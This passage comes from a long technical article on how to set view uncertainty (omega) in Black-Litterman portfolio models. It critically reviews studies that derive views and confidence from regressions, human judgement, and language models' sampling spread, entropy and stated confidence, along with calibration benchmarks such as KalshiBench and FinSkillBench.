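| Pooling by hit rate | Hit rate of 60% | None | 0.60 | 8.6% |

### Learning the uncertainty from data

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Variable Estimation in Bayesian Black-Litterman Models*, remove the investor from the process. They treat the views and omega as latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a statistical model has to infer. In the version they tested, a regression predicts each asset's return from nine indicators derived from that asset's own data. The posterior is the precision-weighted average of the prior and this prediction, with the variance of the regression's errors in place of omega. In effect, this is the past-errors rule with a regression as the forecaster, and a regression can produce a long record much faster than a person.

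They also propose a version for indicators such as interest rates, which influence investors' opinions but aren't specific to any one asset. This version keeps omega as an unknown with its own prior and in general has no exact solution.

The test compared portfolios by Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The ranges below cover five lengths of price history, from 50 to 150 days.

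| | Funds for US industry sectors, 2004–2024 | Dow Jones shares, 1994–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned views | 0.66–0.70 | 0.78–0.87 |
| Markowitz | 0.35–0.57 | 0.45–0.62 |
| Market index | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Equal weights | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of about 50% over the Markowitz portfolios and the indices, with 55% less trading. The improvement over holding equal amounts of every asset is much smaller. The Markowitz portfolios were a weak baseline because their expected returns came from a short stretch of past prices. For an asset like the example share, an annualised average over 50 trading days has a standard error of about 45 percentage points. The new model also used these averages as its prior, in place of market-implied returns, so blending them with almost anything steadier should have helped. The test did not include the same forecasts with a fixed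 omega, which would have isolated the value of learning omega.

### A sweep of 90 settings

Devanathan and colleagues varied omega while keeping the forecasts the same. They simulated monthly investment in US shares, US bonds and gold from 2006 to 2026. Their views were return forecasts from a regression on past returns and public economic data. Their prior was the set of returns that would justify holding 50% shares, 30% bonds and 20% gold. At the standard setting, omega was tau times each asset's variance, much as in He and Litterman's rule. The resulting portfolio, with cash added to limit its volatility, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.77. Their Markowitz portfolio, which used the same forecasts without the prior, had one of 1.08.

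They then tried 90 combinations of nine multipliers for omega, from 0.0001 to 100, and ten values of delta, the reward that investors require for risk. The best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 and a multiplier of 0.0001, which for a single asset would give the view a weight of 0.9999. The model therefore did best when the prior had almost no weight. They conclude that shrinking the forecasts toward the prior did not help in their setting.

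Devanathan and colleagues attribute the shortfall from 1.08 to 0.95 to differences in how the two methods turn forecasts into holdings. Both portfolios were using unshrunk forecasts by then, so the shortfall is not evidence about shrinkage. Their Markowitz method sets the cash and the mix of assets together, under a firm limit on volatility. It also keeps the holdings within a set distance of the 50/30/20 mix, which is a mild form of shrinkage, though they say that removing this limit would change little. The rise from 0.77 to 0.95 is better evidence, but the best combination also raised delta from 2.5 to 20, so the rise can't be attributed to the change in shrinkage alone.

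The prior also deserves some suspicion because it comes from the covariance of only the last 11 trading days. Two turbulent weeks would sharply raise the implied equilibrium returns, and a prior that unstable should get little weight. Longer windows of 21 to 252 days lowered the Sharpe ratio at the standard setting to between 0.66 and 0.70, but they also made the risk estimates slower to react, so this result doesn't show whether a steadier prior would have been more useful.

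A Sharpe ratio measured over 20 years also has a standard error of about 0.2, although portfolios of the same three assets share much of that error. The sweep shows that a conventional omega can give a useful forecast too little weight, but not that forecasts in general do better unshrunk. These forecasts came from a regression that already pulls its coefficients toward zero, and a less cautious person or model might have needed the prior much more.

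### How well do people judge their own uncertainty?

Idzorek's scale and Fuhrer and Hock's intervals both depend on people knowing how wrong they might be. The best-known evidence from finance is a survey of chief financial officers by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, published in 2013 as *Managerial Miscalibration*. The executives gave a low figure that they thought the stock market return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The actual return should have landed between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so only 36% of the time.

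If the errors were normal and centred on zero, the intervals would have to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80% coverage, so the variance they implied was too small by a factor of about 7.5. For a market whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 points, a correct 80% interval spans about 51 points, while an interval with 36% coverage spans about 19.

This does not directly give a correction for omega. The executives gave intervals for the actual return, so their main mistake may have been to underestimate how much the market moves from year to year, which they could have looked up. A rule that requires no judgement does well on a similar task. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 random cases of one stock in one month and found that the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the stock's past returns contained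 the next return 79% of the time. Still, people who overlook uncertainty that anyone can measure are unlikely to be better at judging the error in their own estimate of the expected return, which nobody can observe.

### Grading the evidence instead of the feeling

Intelligence agencies face the same problem when they forecast events. Their analysts give a probability and, separately, a level of confidence, and the reader must combine the two. *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026), a proposal from the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, combines them into one number. It starts from the base rate in comparable cases and moves toward the analyst's probability, with the confidence level determining how far. Jackisch presents this as a rule of analytic practice, with no new mathematics, for people who tend to give base rates too little weight.

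Jackisch's confidence level resembles Idzorek's percentage, except that it is based on four criteria: the quantity of evidence, its quality, the analyst's expertise in the subject and how predictable the phenomenon is.

Suppose two analysts each put the chance of a coup at 50% in a country where the base rate is 10%. One has followed the country for twenty years and has several independent reports from proven sources. The other has read one vivid report from an unknown source. Both may say they feel very sure, because a vivid story is convincing, but the criteria would give the first analyst a higher grade. If that grade were worth a weight of 0.6 and the second analyst's 0.15 (both invented for this example), the final estimates would be 34% and 16%.

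A colleague can check most of these criteria, unlike a feeling. The fourth also covers predictability, which the executives seem to have neglected. They would presumably score well on expertise, but next year's market return is close to unpredictable, and a grade that took this into account would keep their forecasts near the base rate.

External criteria can still fail to track accuracy, as the density of the evidence did in the GlassBallAI project. Only a record of graded forecasts and their outcomes can settle how much weight each grade should get. If analysts grade their own work, their feeling of certainty can still influence the weight, because an analyst who is convinced by a report will tend to rate it as good evidence.

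## How have language models been used to supply the views?

A language model keeps no memory of earlier runs, so a user can ask it for the same forecast ten times and measure how much the answers differ. An analyst asked twice in one afternoon would remember the first answer and mostly repeat it. The spread of the model's answers is easy to collect and is already a variance, which makes it a tempting choice for omega.

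Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used language-model forecasts as the Black-Litterman views for a simulated portfolio of 50 large American companies from June 2024 to February 2025 (*Integrating LLM-Generated Views into Mean-Variance Optimization Using the Black-Litterman Model*). Every two weeks they gave a model the date, a share's daily returns over the previous two weeks, and the company's name, ticker symbol, sector and sub-industry. They asked it to predict the share's average daily return over the next two weeks, as a single number with no explanation. They included no news or financial accounts in the prompt and did not ask the model to state its confidence.

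Each model answered ten times per share. The mean of the ten answers became the view and their variance became omega, with tau set to 0.025. The posterior returns then went into an optimiser that had to invest all the money and could not bet against any share. Lee and colleagues repeated this with four small models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2 7B, Google's Gemma 7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The models' training data ended before the test period, so they could not have memorised the returns.

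| Portfolio | Annualised return | Annualised volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 36.0% | 11.7% | 2.51 |
| Llama | 67.3% | 24.0% | 2.18 |
| S&P 500 index | 11.6% | 13.7% | 0.72 |
| Qwen | 14.9% | 25.3% | 0.60 |
| Markowitz | −1.9% | 28.8% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | −12.8% | 24.9% | −0.51 |
| Gemma | −25.9% | 20.3% | −1.48 |

In Lee and colleagues' test, Llama's portfolio earned the highest return but was twice as volatile as the equally weighted portfolio, and the portfolios of two of the four models lost money. Lee and colleagues still conclude that views from language models "can substantially enhance portfolio performance." The Markowitz portfolio is a weak baseline, as it was in Lin and colleagues' test, because its expected returns seem to have come from only two weeks of past prices.

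### Hindsight, luck and a missing comparison

The 50 companies were the largest in the S&P 500 on March 26, 2025, a month after the test ended. Companies that grew quickly during the test were more likely to make this list, and those that collapsed were likely to drop off it. This hindsight probably explains much of why the equal-weights portfolio, which used no forecasts, earned about 24 points a year more than the index. The models chose from the same list, so it is fairer to compare them with equal weights than with the index. Even that comparison favors concentrated portfolios like Llama's, because the list tended to leave out the companies whose shares would have hurt them most.

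Eight months is also a very short period, and an annualised Sharpe ratio measured over it has a standard error of about 1.2. If four portfolios had the same true ratio and unrelated returns, the best would beat the worst by about 2.5 on average through luck alone. The gap between Llama and Gemma was 3.7. Portfolios drawn from the same 50 shares tend to move together, which reduces the gap expected from luck, so there may well be a real difference between the models. The gap of 0.3 between Llama and equal weights is too small to support any conclusion.

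The October 2025 revision, *LLM-Enhanced Black-Litterman Portfolio Optimization*, reports that portfolios using the top-performing models significantly beat traditional baselines. To get that result, an investor would have had to know in advance which models would perform best. The revision attributes performance mainly to each model's "investment style", and a style that suits one market period may fail in the next.

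The main obstacle to learning about confidence from this test, more than hindsight or luck, is that the first version of the study has no run of the same forecasts with a constant omega. Lee and colleagues would have needed that comparison to find out whether the weighting helped. They attribute Llama's success to its forecasts. Llama produced more extreme values than the other models, especially negative ones, and its portfolios were heavily concentrated in a few shares.

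Weighting by sampling spread could even have done harm. Gemma's forecasts were pessimistic, with a median often below zero. Pessimism that lowers every estimate equally has no effect on an optimiser that must invest everything, because only the differences between shares matter. But weighting by spread can make the effect unequal. For example, a pessimistic model might forecast −5% for two shares, A and B, each with a prior of 5%, a prior standard deviation of 2 points and unrelated prior errors. If its answers have a standard deviation of 1 point for A and 4 points for B, the forecasts get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the posterior is −3% for A and 3% for B. The optimiser would then hold much more of B, although the model made the same forecast for both. With a constant omega, the two estimates would have stayed equal and the pessimism would not have affected the portfolio.

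### Why spread is different from error

The trouble with sampling spread is that it measures how much a model's answers vary, while omega should measure how far they are from the truth. Write each answer as the true expected return plus two errors, b and e. The error b is the same in every run, because it comes from the model's training and from the facts in the prompt. The error e changes from run to run. Averaging n answers divides the variance of e by n and leaves b as it was, so if the two errors are unrelated, the correct omega for the average is

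ω = Var(b) + Var(e)/n

The variance of the answers to one question estimates only Var(e), because b never changes between them.

If b has a standard deviation of 4 points and e has one of 1 point, the correct omega for the average of ten answers is 16.1. For the share with a prior of 5% and a view of 11%, this gives the view a weight of 0.2 and results in a posterior of 6.2%. Setting omega from the sampling spread gives a value of 1, which raises the weight to 0.8 and the posterior to 9.8%. Asking a thousand times would make the estimate of e's variance more precise but provide no information about b's variance of 16.

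The method also has a less serious error in the opposite direction. The view is an average of ten answers, but omega is the variance of a single answer. If the ten answers had no error in common, this omega would be ten times too large.

Sampling spread could still be useful if b tends to be largest for the shares on which the answers vary most. The spread would then rank the forecasts correctly, and a multiplier fitted to past errors could correct its level. The ranking would have to be tested empirically, and a portfolio's Sharpe ratio can't be used to test it.

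The spread also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words and digits is. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model forecasts a daily return of 0.1% with probability 60%, and 0% or 0.2% with probability 20% each. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the chance of 0.1% to 82%. The average forecast is still 0.1%, but the variance of the forecasts falls by more than half, even though the model has no new information about the share.

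At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable option, so all ten answers are identical, apart from small technical variations. Omega is then zero and the view gets a weight of 1, however wrong it is. Even at higher temperatures, a model that gives one number a probability of 95% will return it ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues do not report the temperature they used or the variances they obtained.

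Ten answers are also too few to measure a variance well. If the answers follow a normal distribution with a true variance of 1, the estimate from ten of them will fall between 0.3 and 2.1 about 95% of the time. In the share example, that range gives weights from 0.93 down to 0.65. Two shares could therefore get quite different weights by chance, even if the true variance of the model's answers is the same for both.

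### Tau and daily returns

Unlike He and Litterman's omega, an omega taken from sampling spread does not contain tau, so the choice of tau strongly affects the posterior mean. If the prior is compared to an average of past returns, a tau of 0.025 gives it the weight of 40 observations, which would be 40 years of data with yearly returns. Lee and colleagues' views are daily returns, and if their covariance matrix is also daily, as the formula requires, 40 observations cover only eight weeks.

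For a share whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the prior's standard deviation is then 0.2 points a day, or 50 points a year. Almost any view outweighs a prior this vague. The table uses a prior of 0.02% a day, or 5% a year, and a view of 0.5% a day. The last column is the daily figure multiplied by 252 trading days, without compounding.

| Standard deviation of the answers (points a day) | Weight on the view | Posterior, per day | Posterior, per year |
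|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50% | 126% |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.47% | 119% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40% | 102% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.26% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.09% | 22% |

No large company's shares have an expected return of 102% a year. A forecast of 0.5% a day sounds modest, and a model could easily give it after seeing two good weeks. A daily tau equivalent to a yearly tau of 0.025 would be 252 times smaller, about 0.0001. With that tau, the weight in the third row would be about 0.016 instead of 0.80, and the posterior would be about 7% a year.

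Lee and colleagues suggest that future work could tune such settings over a separate validation period. Because the posterior mean depends only on the ratio of omega to tau, dividing tau by a number has the same effect on it as multiplying every omega by that number. In the earlier example, where the spread gave an omega of 1 instead of 16.1, dividing tau by 16 would lower the weight from 0.8 to the correct 0.2. Tuning tau can therefore correct the overall level of the model's confidence, but not the ranking. It also has no effect on a share with ten identical answers, because omega is then zero and the view gets full weight at any tau.

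### Entropy over three labels

Florencio derives omega from a single answer. The model receives a structured company profile and divides 100% of probability among the labels bullish, neutral and bearish. Each label stands for a return. In Florencio's example, bullish means 20% and bearish means −15%. For neutral, Florencio suggests using the prior return in the general method. The view is the probability-weighted average of the three returns.

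For one of Florencio's two invented companies, OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned 60% to bullish, 25% to neutral and 15% to bearish. Applied to the share with a prior of 5%, these figures give a view of 0.6 × 20 + 0.25 × 5 − 0.15 × 15 = 11%.

Omega depends on the entropy of the three probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here Σ is an ordinary sum over the labels. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and is highest, at ln 3 (about 1.10), when each label has a third. The answer above has an entropy of 0.94, or 85% of the maximum. Florencio's general formula uses this percentage to place omega between two limits that the user chooses. The worked example uses the remaining 15% as the confidence on Idzorek's scale, which would move the estimate for the share from 5% to 5.9%.

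This method works at a temperature of zero, the setting in Florencio's example, because the answer itself includes probabilities. But these describe how likely each outcome is, whereas omega should reflect doubt about the percentages themselves. If the three percentages are right, the expected return is 11% and there is no reason to pull it back toward 5%. The chance of a bad outcome has already lowered the view from 20% to 11%, and using the entropy counts it again. A careful reading of the accounts and a guess from the company's name could both produce 60, 25 and 15, and the method would give them equal weight.

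Entropy also doesn't depend on what the labels mean. An even split between bullish and bearish has the same entropy as an even split between bullish and neutral, although the two possible returns are 35 points apart in the first case and 15 in the second.

Combining several assessments of a company as independent estimates makes omega smaller, even if they contradict each other. To offset this, Florencio adds a penalty that multiplies omega by 1 + λV, where V is the variance of the assessments' return forecasts and λ is a constant the user chooses. If one assessment forecasts a return of 20% and another −15%, both with certainty, V is only about 0.03, because the formula uses returns in decimal form. With λ at 1, omega would rise by about 3%, and doubling omega would take a λ of about 33.

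Florencio lists calibration among the method's properties, on the grounds that higher entropy leads to a weaker update. Calibration usually means agreement with outcomes, which the example can't test because its companies are invented. The example was meant only to show that the calculation runs, but its result is odd because one company's expected return falls from 7.99% to 7.69% despite a bullish view. The paper's table puts that view at 8.0%, barely above the prior, although the formula gives 9.75%. The bearish view on the other company then lowers both estimates, because the two companies' returns have a correlation of 0.25.

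### Sentiment and volatility

Other designs use language models to score the tone of financial news. *Enhancing portfolio optimization with multi-LLM sentiment aggregation* (2025) uses sentiment scores from three models trained on financial text. An LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, combines the scores into views. The paper reports a Sharpe ratio of 3.02, but that ratio also depends on the assets, the period and the forecasts, so a high value is not evidence that the weights were right.

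A sentiment score takes more work to convert into a view than a return forecast does. A very favourable story about a company implies no particular return, and the share price may already have risen by the time a model reads it. Merging scores from several models evens out their individual quirks, which repeated runs of one model cannot do. But if the models all read the same misleading press release, their scores may be close together and wrong, and the small spread would then give a bad view a large weight.

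Hoang (2025), in *The Role of AI Recommendations in Extending the Black-Litterman Portfolio*, had ChatGPT generate consensus analyst opinions as inputs and used weekly prices from January 2018 to May 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so its training data may well describe what happened in the earlier years. A model trained on the outcomes will look more accurate in such a test than it can be in live use. Fitting omega to its errors in that test would make omega too small for new forecasts.

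*Black-Litterman Portfolio Optimization with Asset Universe Given by Large Language Models*, by Kong, Min and colleagues, uses ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, only to pick the shares. Gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, forecasts the returns. The confidence in each forecast comes from a GJR-GARCH model, which predicts a share's volatility from its recent price movements and reacts more strongly to falls than to rises.

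Setting omega from a volatility forecast removes the language model's assessment of its own accuracy from the calculation, and the forecast can soon be checked against actual prices. Kolm and colleagues' objection to He and Litterman's rule still applies, because a share with low volatility may be hard to forecast. The effect on the weight also depends on how quickly the prior covariance matrix responds to changes in volatility. Suppose omega is tau times the predicted variance, and a share's predicted volatility doubles from 20 to 40 points in a crisis, raising omega from 4 to 16. If the matrix is estimated from many years of data and barely changes, the weight on the view falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the matrix uses the same volatility forecast, the prior variance also rises to 16 and the weight stays at 0.5.

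### Agents that carry out the calculation

In these designs, the language model supplies an input and ordinary code does the blending. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do the blending too. In 40 of its tasks, the agent receives market weights and a covariance matrix for 30 shares, and two to four analyst views with a confidence level for each. It must return the posterior returns and the best portfolio. Because the views are provided, these tasks test only the calculation.

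The agents scored an average of 0.153 out of 1 when they worked unaided, 0.375 when they could use human-written instructions and tested scripts, and 0.147 when they first wrote their own instructions. These averages cover eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and leave out a ninth that scored zero on every task in the benchmark. Only the agents given the human-written instructions and scripts could run code. The others had to work through the matrix algebra in text, so their low scores are weak evidence of whether they understood the method.

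With the scripts available, the average score was still well below half marks, even though the scoring is lenient. Half of the score depends on the posterior returns, and an answer earns partial credit for them until its average error reaches 5 percentage points. Bek and colleagues say one common failure is using a set of expected returns as the prior instead of deriving the prior from market weights. This removes the market from the calculation, so the posterior only combines two forecasts. If another forecaster's 12% replaces the market's 5%, a view of 11% with a weight of 0.8 gives a posterior of 11.2% instead of 9.8%.

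People make mistakes with the method as well. Bek and colleagues found before their evaluation that their own code had been overwriting each analyst view with the next one, and they corrected it. Their rule for turning confidence into omega is also unusual. For a view with confidence C, the benchmark's reference solution uses

ω = prior variance × (1 − C)

The weight on a single view is then 1/(2 − C). At 100% confidence the weight is 1, as on Idzorek's scale, but at 0% it is one half instead of zero. If an analyst gave the 11% forecast a confidence of 10%, the posterior would be 5.6% on Idzorek's scale and 8.2% under the benchmark's rule. An agent that used Idzorek's conversion would therefore lose marks.

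## Does a language model's stated confidence track its errors?

An investor can turn almost any expression of certainty into an omega, but the resulting weight is right only if the stated confidence matches the model's errors. Most researchers who have checked this looked at the level of confidence, counting how often the truth falls inside a model's intervals or how often events happen when a model gives them a 90% chance. Fewer have checked the ranking, meaning whether the model's errors are smaller when it is more confident. The ranking matters more for weighting because a multiplier can correct only the level.

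### Intervals around facts

Questions that already have an answer give the cleanest test because they involve no future randomness. A correct interval for such a question reflects only the model's uncertainty about its own estimate, which is also what omega should measure.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 such questions to eleven models. They asked, for example, what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness and what percentage of Americans had ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They calculated the answers from raw data on personality, health and jobs, so the models had to estimate them instead of recalling published figures. Each model gave a best estimate and a 95% interval.

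The intervals contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 9.5%. If the errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero, Opus's intervals would have to be about 3.5 times as wide to reach 95% coverage, and Haiku's about 16 times as wide. The finance executives in the earlier survey needed intervals 2.7 times as wide.

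Opus was also far more accurate, with a median error of about 23% of the true value, against about 90% for Haiku. Its higher coverage may therefore come from better estimates rather than from stated confidence that better tracks its errors. Haiku also gave no usable answer to a quarter of the questions. Most unusable answers in the study were refusals or requests for clarification, which also express doubt but are not counted in coverage.

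Some of the errors were consistently in one direction. On one American health survey, the models' median answer was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. Widening an interval can make it include the true value, but the estimate at its centre remains too low, which violates the Black-Litterman formula's assumption that views are unbiased.

Hobor and colleagues ran the models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Higher effort widened the intervals, but they did not contain the truth significantly more often. The extra width was either too small to matter or was added on the wrong questions. Hobor and colleagues describe a similar result from OpenEstimate, a benchmark by Marzoev and colleagues that asks for whole probability distributions. The six models tested there were often inaccurate and overconfident. Changing how the questions were asked improved their performance modestly, and changing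 the reasoning effort made little difference.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on Fermi problems, which ask for rough order-of-magnitude estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. On the paper's benchmark, FermiEval, the models' 99% confidence intervals contained the right answer 65% of the time on average.

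Epstein and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o mini for a higher confidence level hardly changed its coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value. Coverage was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. They suggest that a model behaves as if it based its intervals on only part of its probability distribution. If that part holds 65% of the probability, a 99% interval covers 64% of the full distribution and a 90% interval covers 58.5%. This explains why coverage stays so low, although the observed coverage varies even less with the requested confidence level than the theory predicts.

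The confidence level requested in the prompt can therefore affect omega more than the model's information does. Suppose a model forecasts a return of 11% on the example share and gives the same interval for the expected return, 6% to 16%, whichever confidence level the user requests. Treated as a 90% interval, it implies a standard deviation of 3.0 points and a weight of 0.30 on the view; treated as a 99% interval, it implies 1.9 points and 0.51.

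### Intervals around returns

GPT-4o did far better on stock returns in a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues. They gave the model up to ten years of an unnamed stock's monthly returns and asked for an 80% interval for the next month. The intervals contained the actual return 76.9% of the time, close to the target. Intervals based on simple historical percentiles contained it 79% of the time.

This task required little insight, because the model could read the spread of returns from the data in the prompt. Its estimates of the expected return were much worse, averaging 2.2% a month when actual returns averaged 1.1%. That error amounts to about 13 percentage points a year, enough to seriously harm a portfolio built on the forecasts.

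The bias barely affects the coverage. The model's intervals were 23.4 points wide on average, which for normally distributed returns corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9.1 points and a variance of 83. A bias of 1.1 points adds only 1.2 to that variance. An interval can therefore describe a stock's volatility well even when the forecast at its centre is badly wrong. Good coverage of returns is almost no evidence about omega, so the 2024 result is no reason to doubt the much worse figures for facts.

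### Event probabilities

For events, researchers often assess the level of stated confidence with the expected calibration error. They group forecasts into bands by stated probability, compare the average forecast in each band with how often the events happened, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its band. The error is zero if the two match in every band, for example if events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time.

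Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people trade contracts on events. The test, KalshiBench, covered sports, politics, entertainment and ten other categories. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and 40% resolved "yes". Forecasting 40% for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.24.

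| Model | Calibration error | Brier score | Average confidence in its own answer | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.227 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 0.339 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 0.346 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 0.347 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 0.433 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the constant forecast. The other four models' calibration errors and Brier scores are probably too high, because some models seem to have misread the prompt. It asked for a yes-or-no answer, then a number from 0 to 100 giving the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but gave a number below 50 only once. It was probably stating its confidence in its own answer, so a confident "no" was scored as a near-certain "yes".

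If all of GPT-5.2's numbers are read as confidence in its own answers, its Brier score falls to about 0.25, roughly level with the constant forecast. Its confidence then averages 80% and 65% of its answers are right, so it is still overconfident, but by 15 points instead of 40. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi also gave some numbers that don't match their answers. DeepSeek, for example, answered "no" 204 times but gave a number below 50 only 42 times. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly consistent, so the gap between it and the others partly reflects which models followed the instruction.

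The last two columns of the table avoid the problem, because they depend only on how far each number is from 50 and on whether the yes-or-no answer was right. They show that all five models are overconfident, by 5 to 16 points.

Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, based mainly on GPT-5.2, which ran at its highest reasoning setting and had the largest error. The misread prompt may account for most of that error, and Nel did not run GPT-5.2 with less reasoning for comparison. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of trading agents, repeats the conclusion without these caveats.

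A small sample also inflates the calibration error. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of about 0.06 on 300 questions spread evenly over ten bands, because the observed frequency in each band of 30 differs by chance from the true frequency. This noise could account for up to half of Claude Opus 4.5's error of 0.120.

Larger tests that asked only for a probability found smaller errors. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,614 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The stated probabilities had calibration errors ranging from 0.104 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.164 for Qwen3-8B. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, Qwen3-32B had an error of 0.097, about a third of what Nel found for a much larger Qwen model. Dai and colleagues excluded sports, cryptocurrency and weather,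 so their questions differed from Nel's, but the lower error is consistent with the explanation that Nel's prompt confused some models.

Smaller errors did not make the forecasts useful on their own. In the main test by Dai and colleagues, 83% of the questions resolved "no", so a constant forecast of 17% would have had a Brier score of 0.141. The seven models' stated probabilities scored worse, between 0.146 and 0.185.

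The models in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) did a little better. Li and colleagues gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions, with no access to news or other context. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, the base rate scored 0.216 and four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Qwen2.5-32B was indistinguishable from the base rate, and its 7B version was worse.

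Three of the four Claude models had training data from after June 2025, in one case up to January 2026, according to Li and colleagues' own list, although they treat these later questions as new to all the models. Only Claude Opus 4.1, whose data ended in March 2025, could not have seen any of the outcomes. It had the best score of all, so leaked answers probably do not explain the improvement over the base rate.

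Developers have since released stronger models than any in these tests. The figures show how wrong a model's stated confidence can be, but users can't rely on them to decide how much to correct a current model's confidence.

### Are the surest forecasts the best ones?

Nel's results also allow a check of the ranking. The table below shows how often each model's yes-or-no answer was right over all questions, and over those where it stated more than 70%, 80% and 90% confidence in either direction.

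| Model | All answers | Above 70% | Above 80% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 73% | 77% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 75% | 76% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 74% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 68% | 67% | 68% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek gave better answers when they stated higher confidence, but for Qwen confidence made almost no difference. This matters for weighting because Qwen and DeepSeek were right about equally often overall, yet only DeepSeek's stated confidence would have helped a user pick out its better answers. The figures are rough, since DeepSeek's 85% comes from fewer than 50 answers.

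This test is easy to pass because a forecast of 95% should come true more often than one of 60%, even if the forecaster is equally unsure of both numbers. Omega depends instead on how certain the forecaster is about the probability itself.

Dai and colleagues tested this second-order confidence on their 1,614 questions. They put the forecasts in order of uncertainty, using three measures in turn, and plotted how the Brier score changed from the most certain forecasts to the least certain:

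- **Verbal confidence.** The model gave a confidence score after its forecast. The scores were a noisy guide, and higher confidence did not reliably go with a lower Brier score.
- **Sampling spread.** The variance of the model's repeated answers was more informative, but it distinguished poorly among the most uncertain forecasts.
- **A trained calibrator.** A small separate model, trained on past outcomes and human forecasts, estimated the uncertainty. Its variance followed the Brier score most consistently.

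This is bad news for anyone who wants to use the model's own confidence score as a weight. The comparison has a weakness, though, because the Brier score is a poor measure of the error that omega describes. Write t for the true chance of an event and p for the forecast. The expected Brier score is then

(p − t)² + t(1 − t)

Omega should reflect only the first term, the error in the forecast probability. The second term is the randomness of the event, which would remain even if the forecast were perfect.

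Suppose a model forecasts 50% for each of 100 events. If each event has a 50% chance of happening, the forecasts are perfect. If half the events are certain to happen and the other half certain not to, every forecast is off by 50 points. The average Brier score is 0.25 in both cases. For the same reason, Dai and colleagues add human forecasts when training their calibrator, which can't learn how uncertain a probability is from outcomes alone.

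The weakness favours the calibrator, whose uncertainty comes from beta distributions. For a given number of observations, their variance is largest when p is 50%. Even when p is the true probability, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is also largest at 50%. So a calibrator that treated every forecast as worth the same number of observations, and couldn't tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones, would still appear to rank them well. The weakness also favours sampling spread, because answers close to 0% or 100% have less room to vary.

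Verbal confidence does not have this advantage when a model uses it as intended. A model may be right to be very sure of a 50% forecast, as with a coin toss, but the forecast will still have a high Brier score. The plots therefore show that verbal confidence predicts the Brier score badly, but not whether it predicts the error in the probability. A better test would compare each forecast with a second estimate of the true chance, such as a market price.

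### Confidence with money at stake

In finance, Chen and colleagues tried most directly to use stated confidence. They gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten stocks at a time and asked it to rank them by the next week's returns and give its confidence. Its confidence averaged 0.73. Adjusting the forecasts for confidence did not make them more accurate.

GPT-4o favoured stocks that had recently risen, but weekly returns in the sample tended to reverse, so the stocks it ranked highly tended to do worse afterwards. Giving more weight to its confident forecasts could help only if it were more confident when it avoided this mistake.

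Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes Alpha Arena, a live contest in which six models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency futures. Every few minutes, each model received prices and other market data and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. It also chose the size of its positions and gave a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each action. Ren and colleagues report that stated confidence did not track performance.

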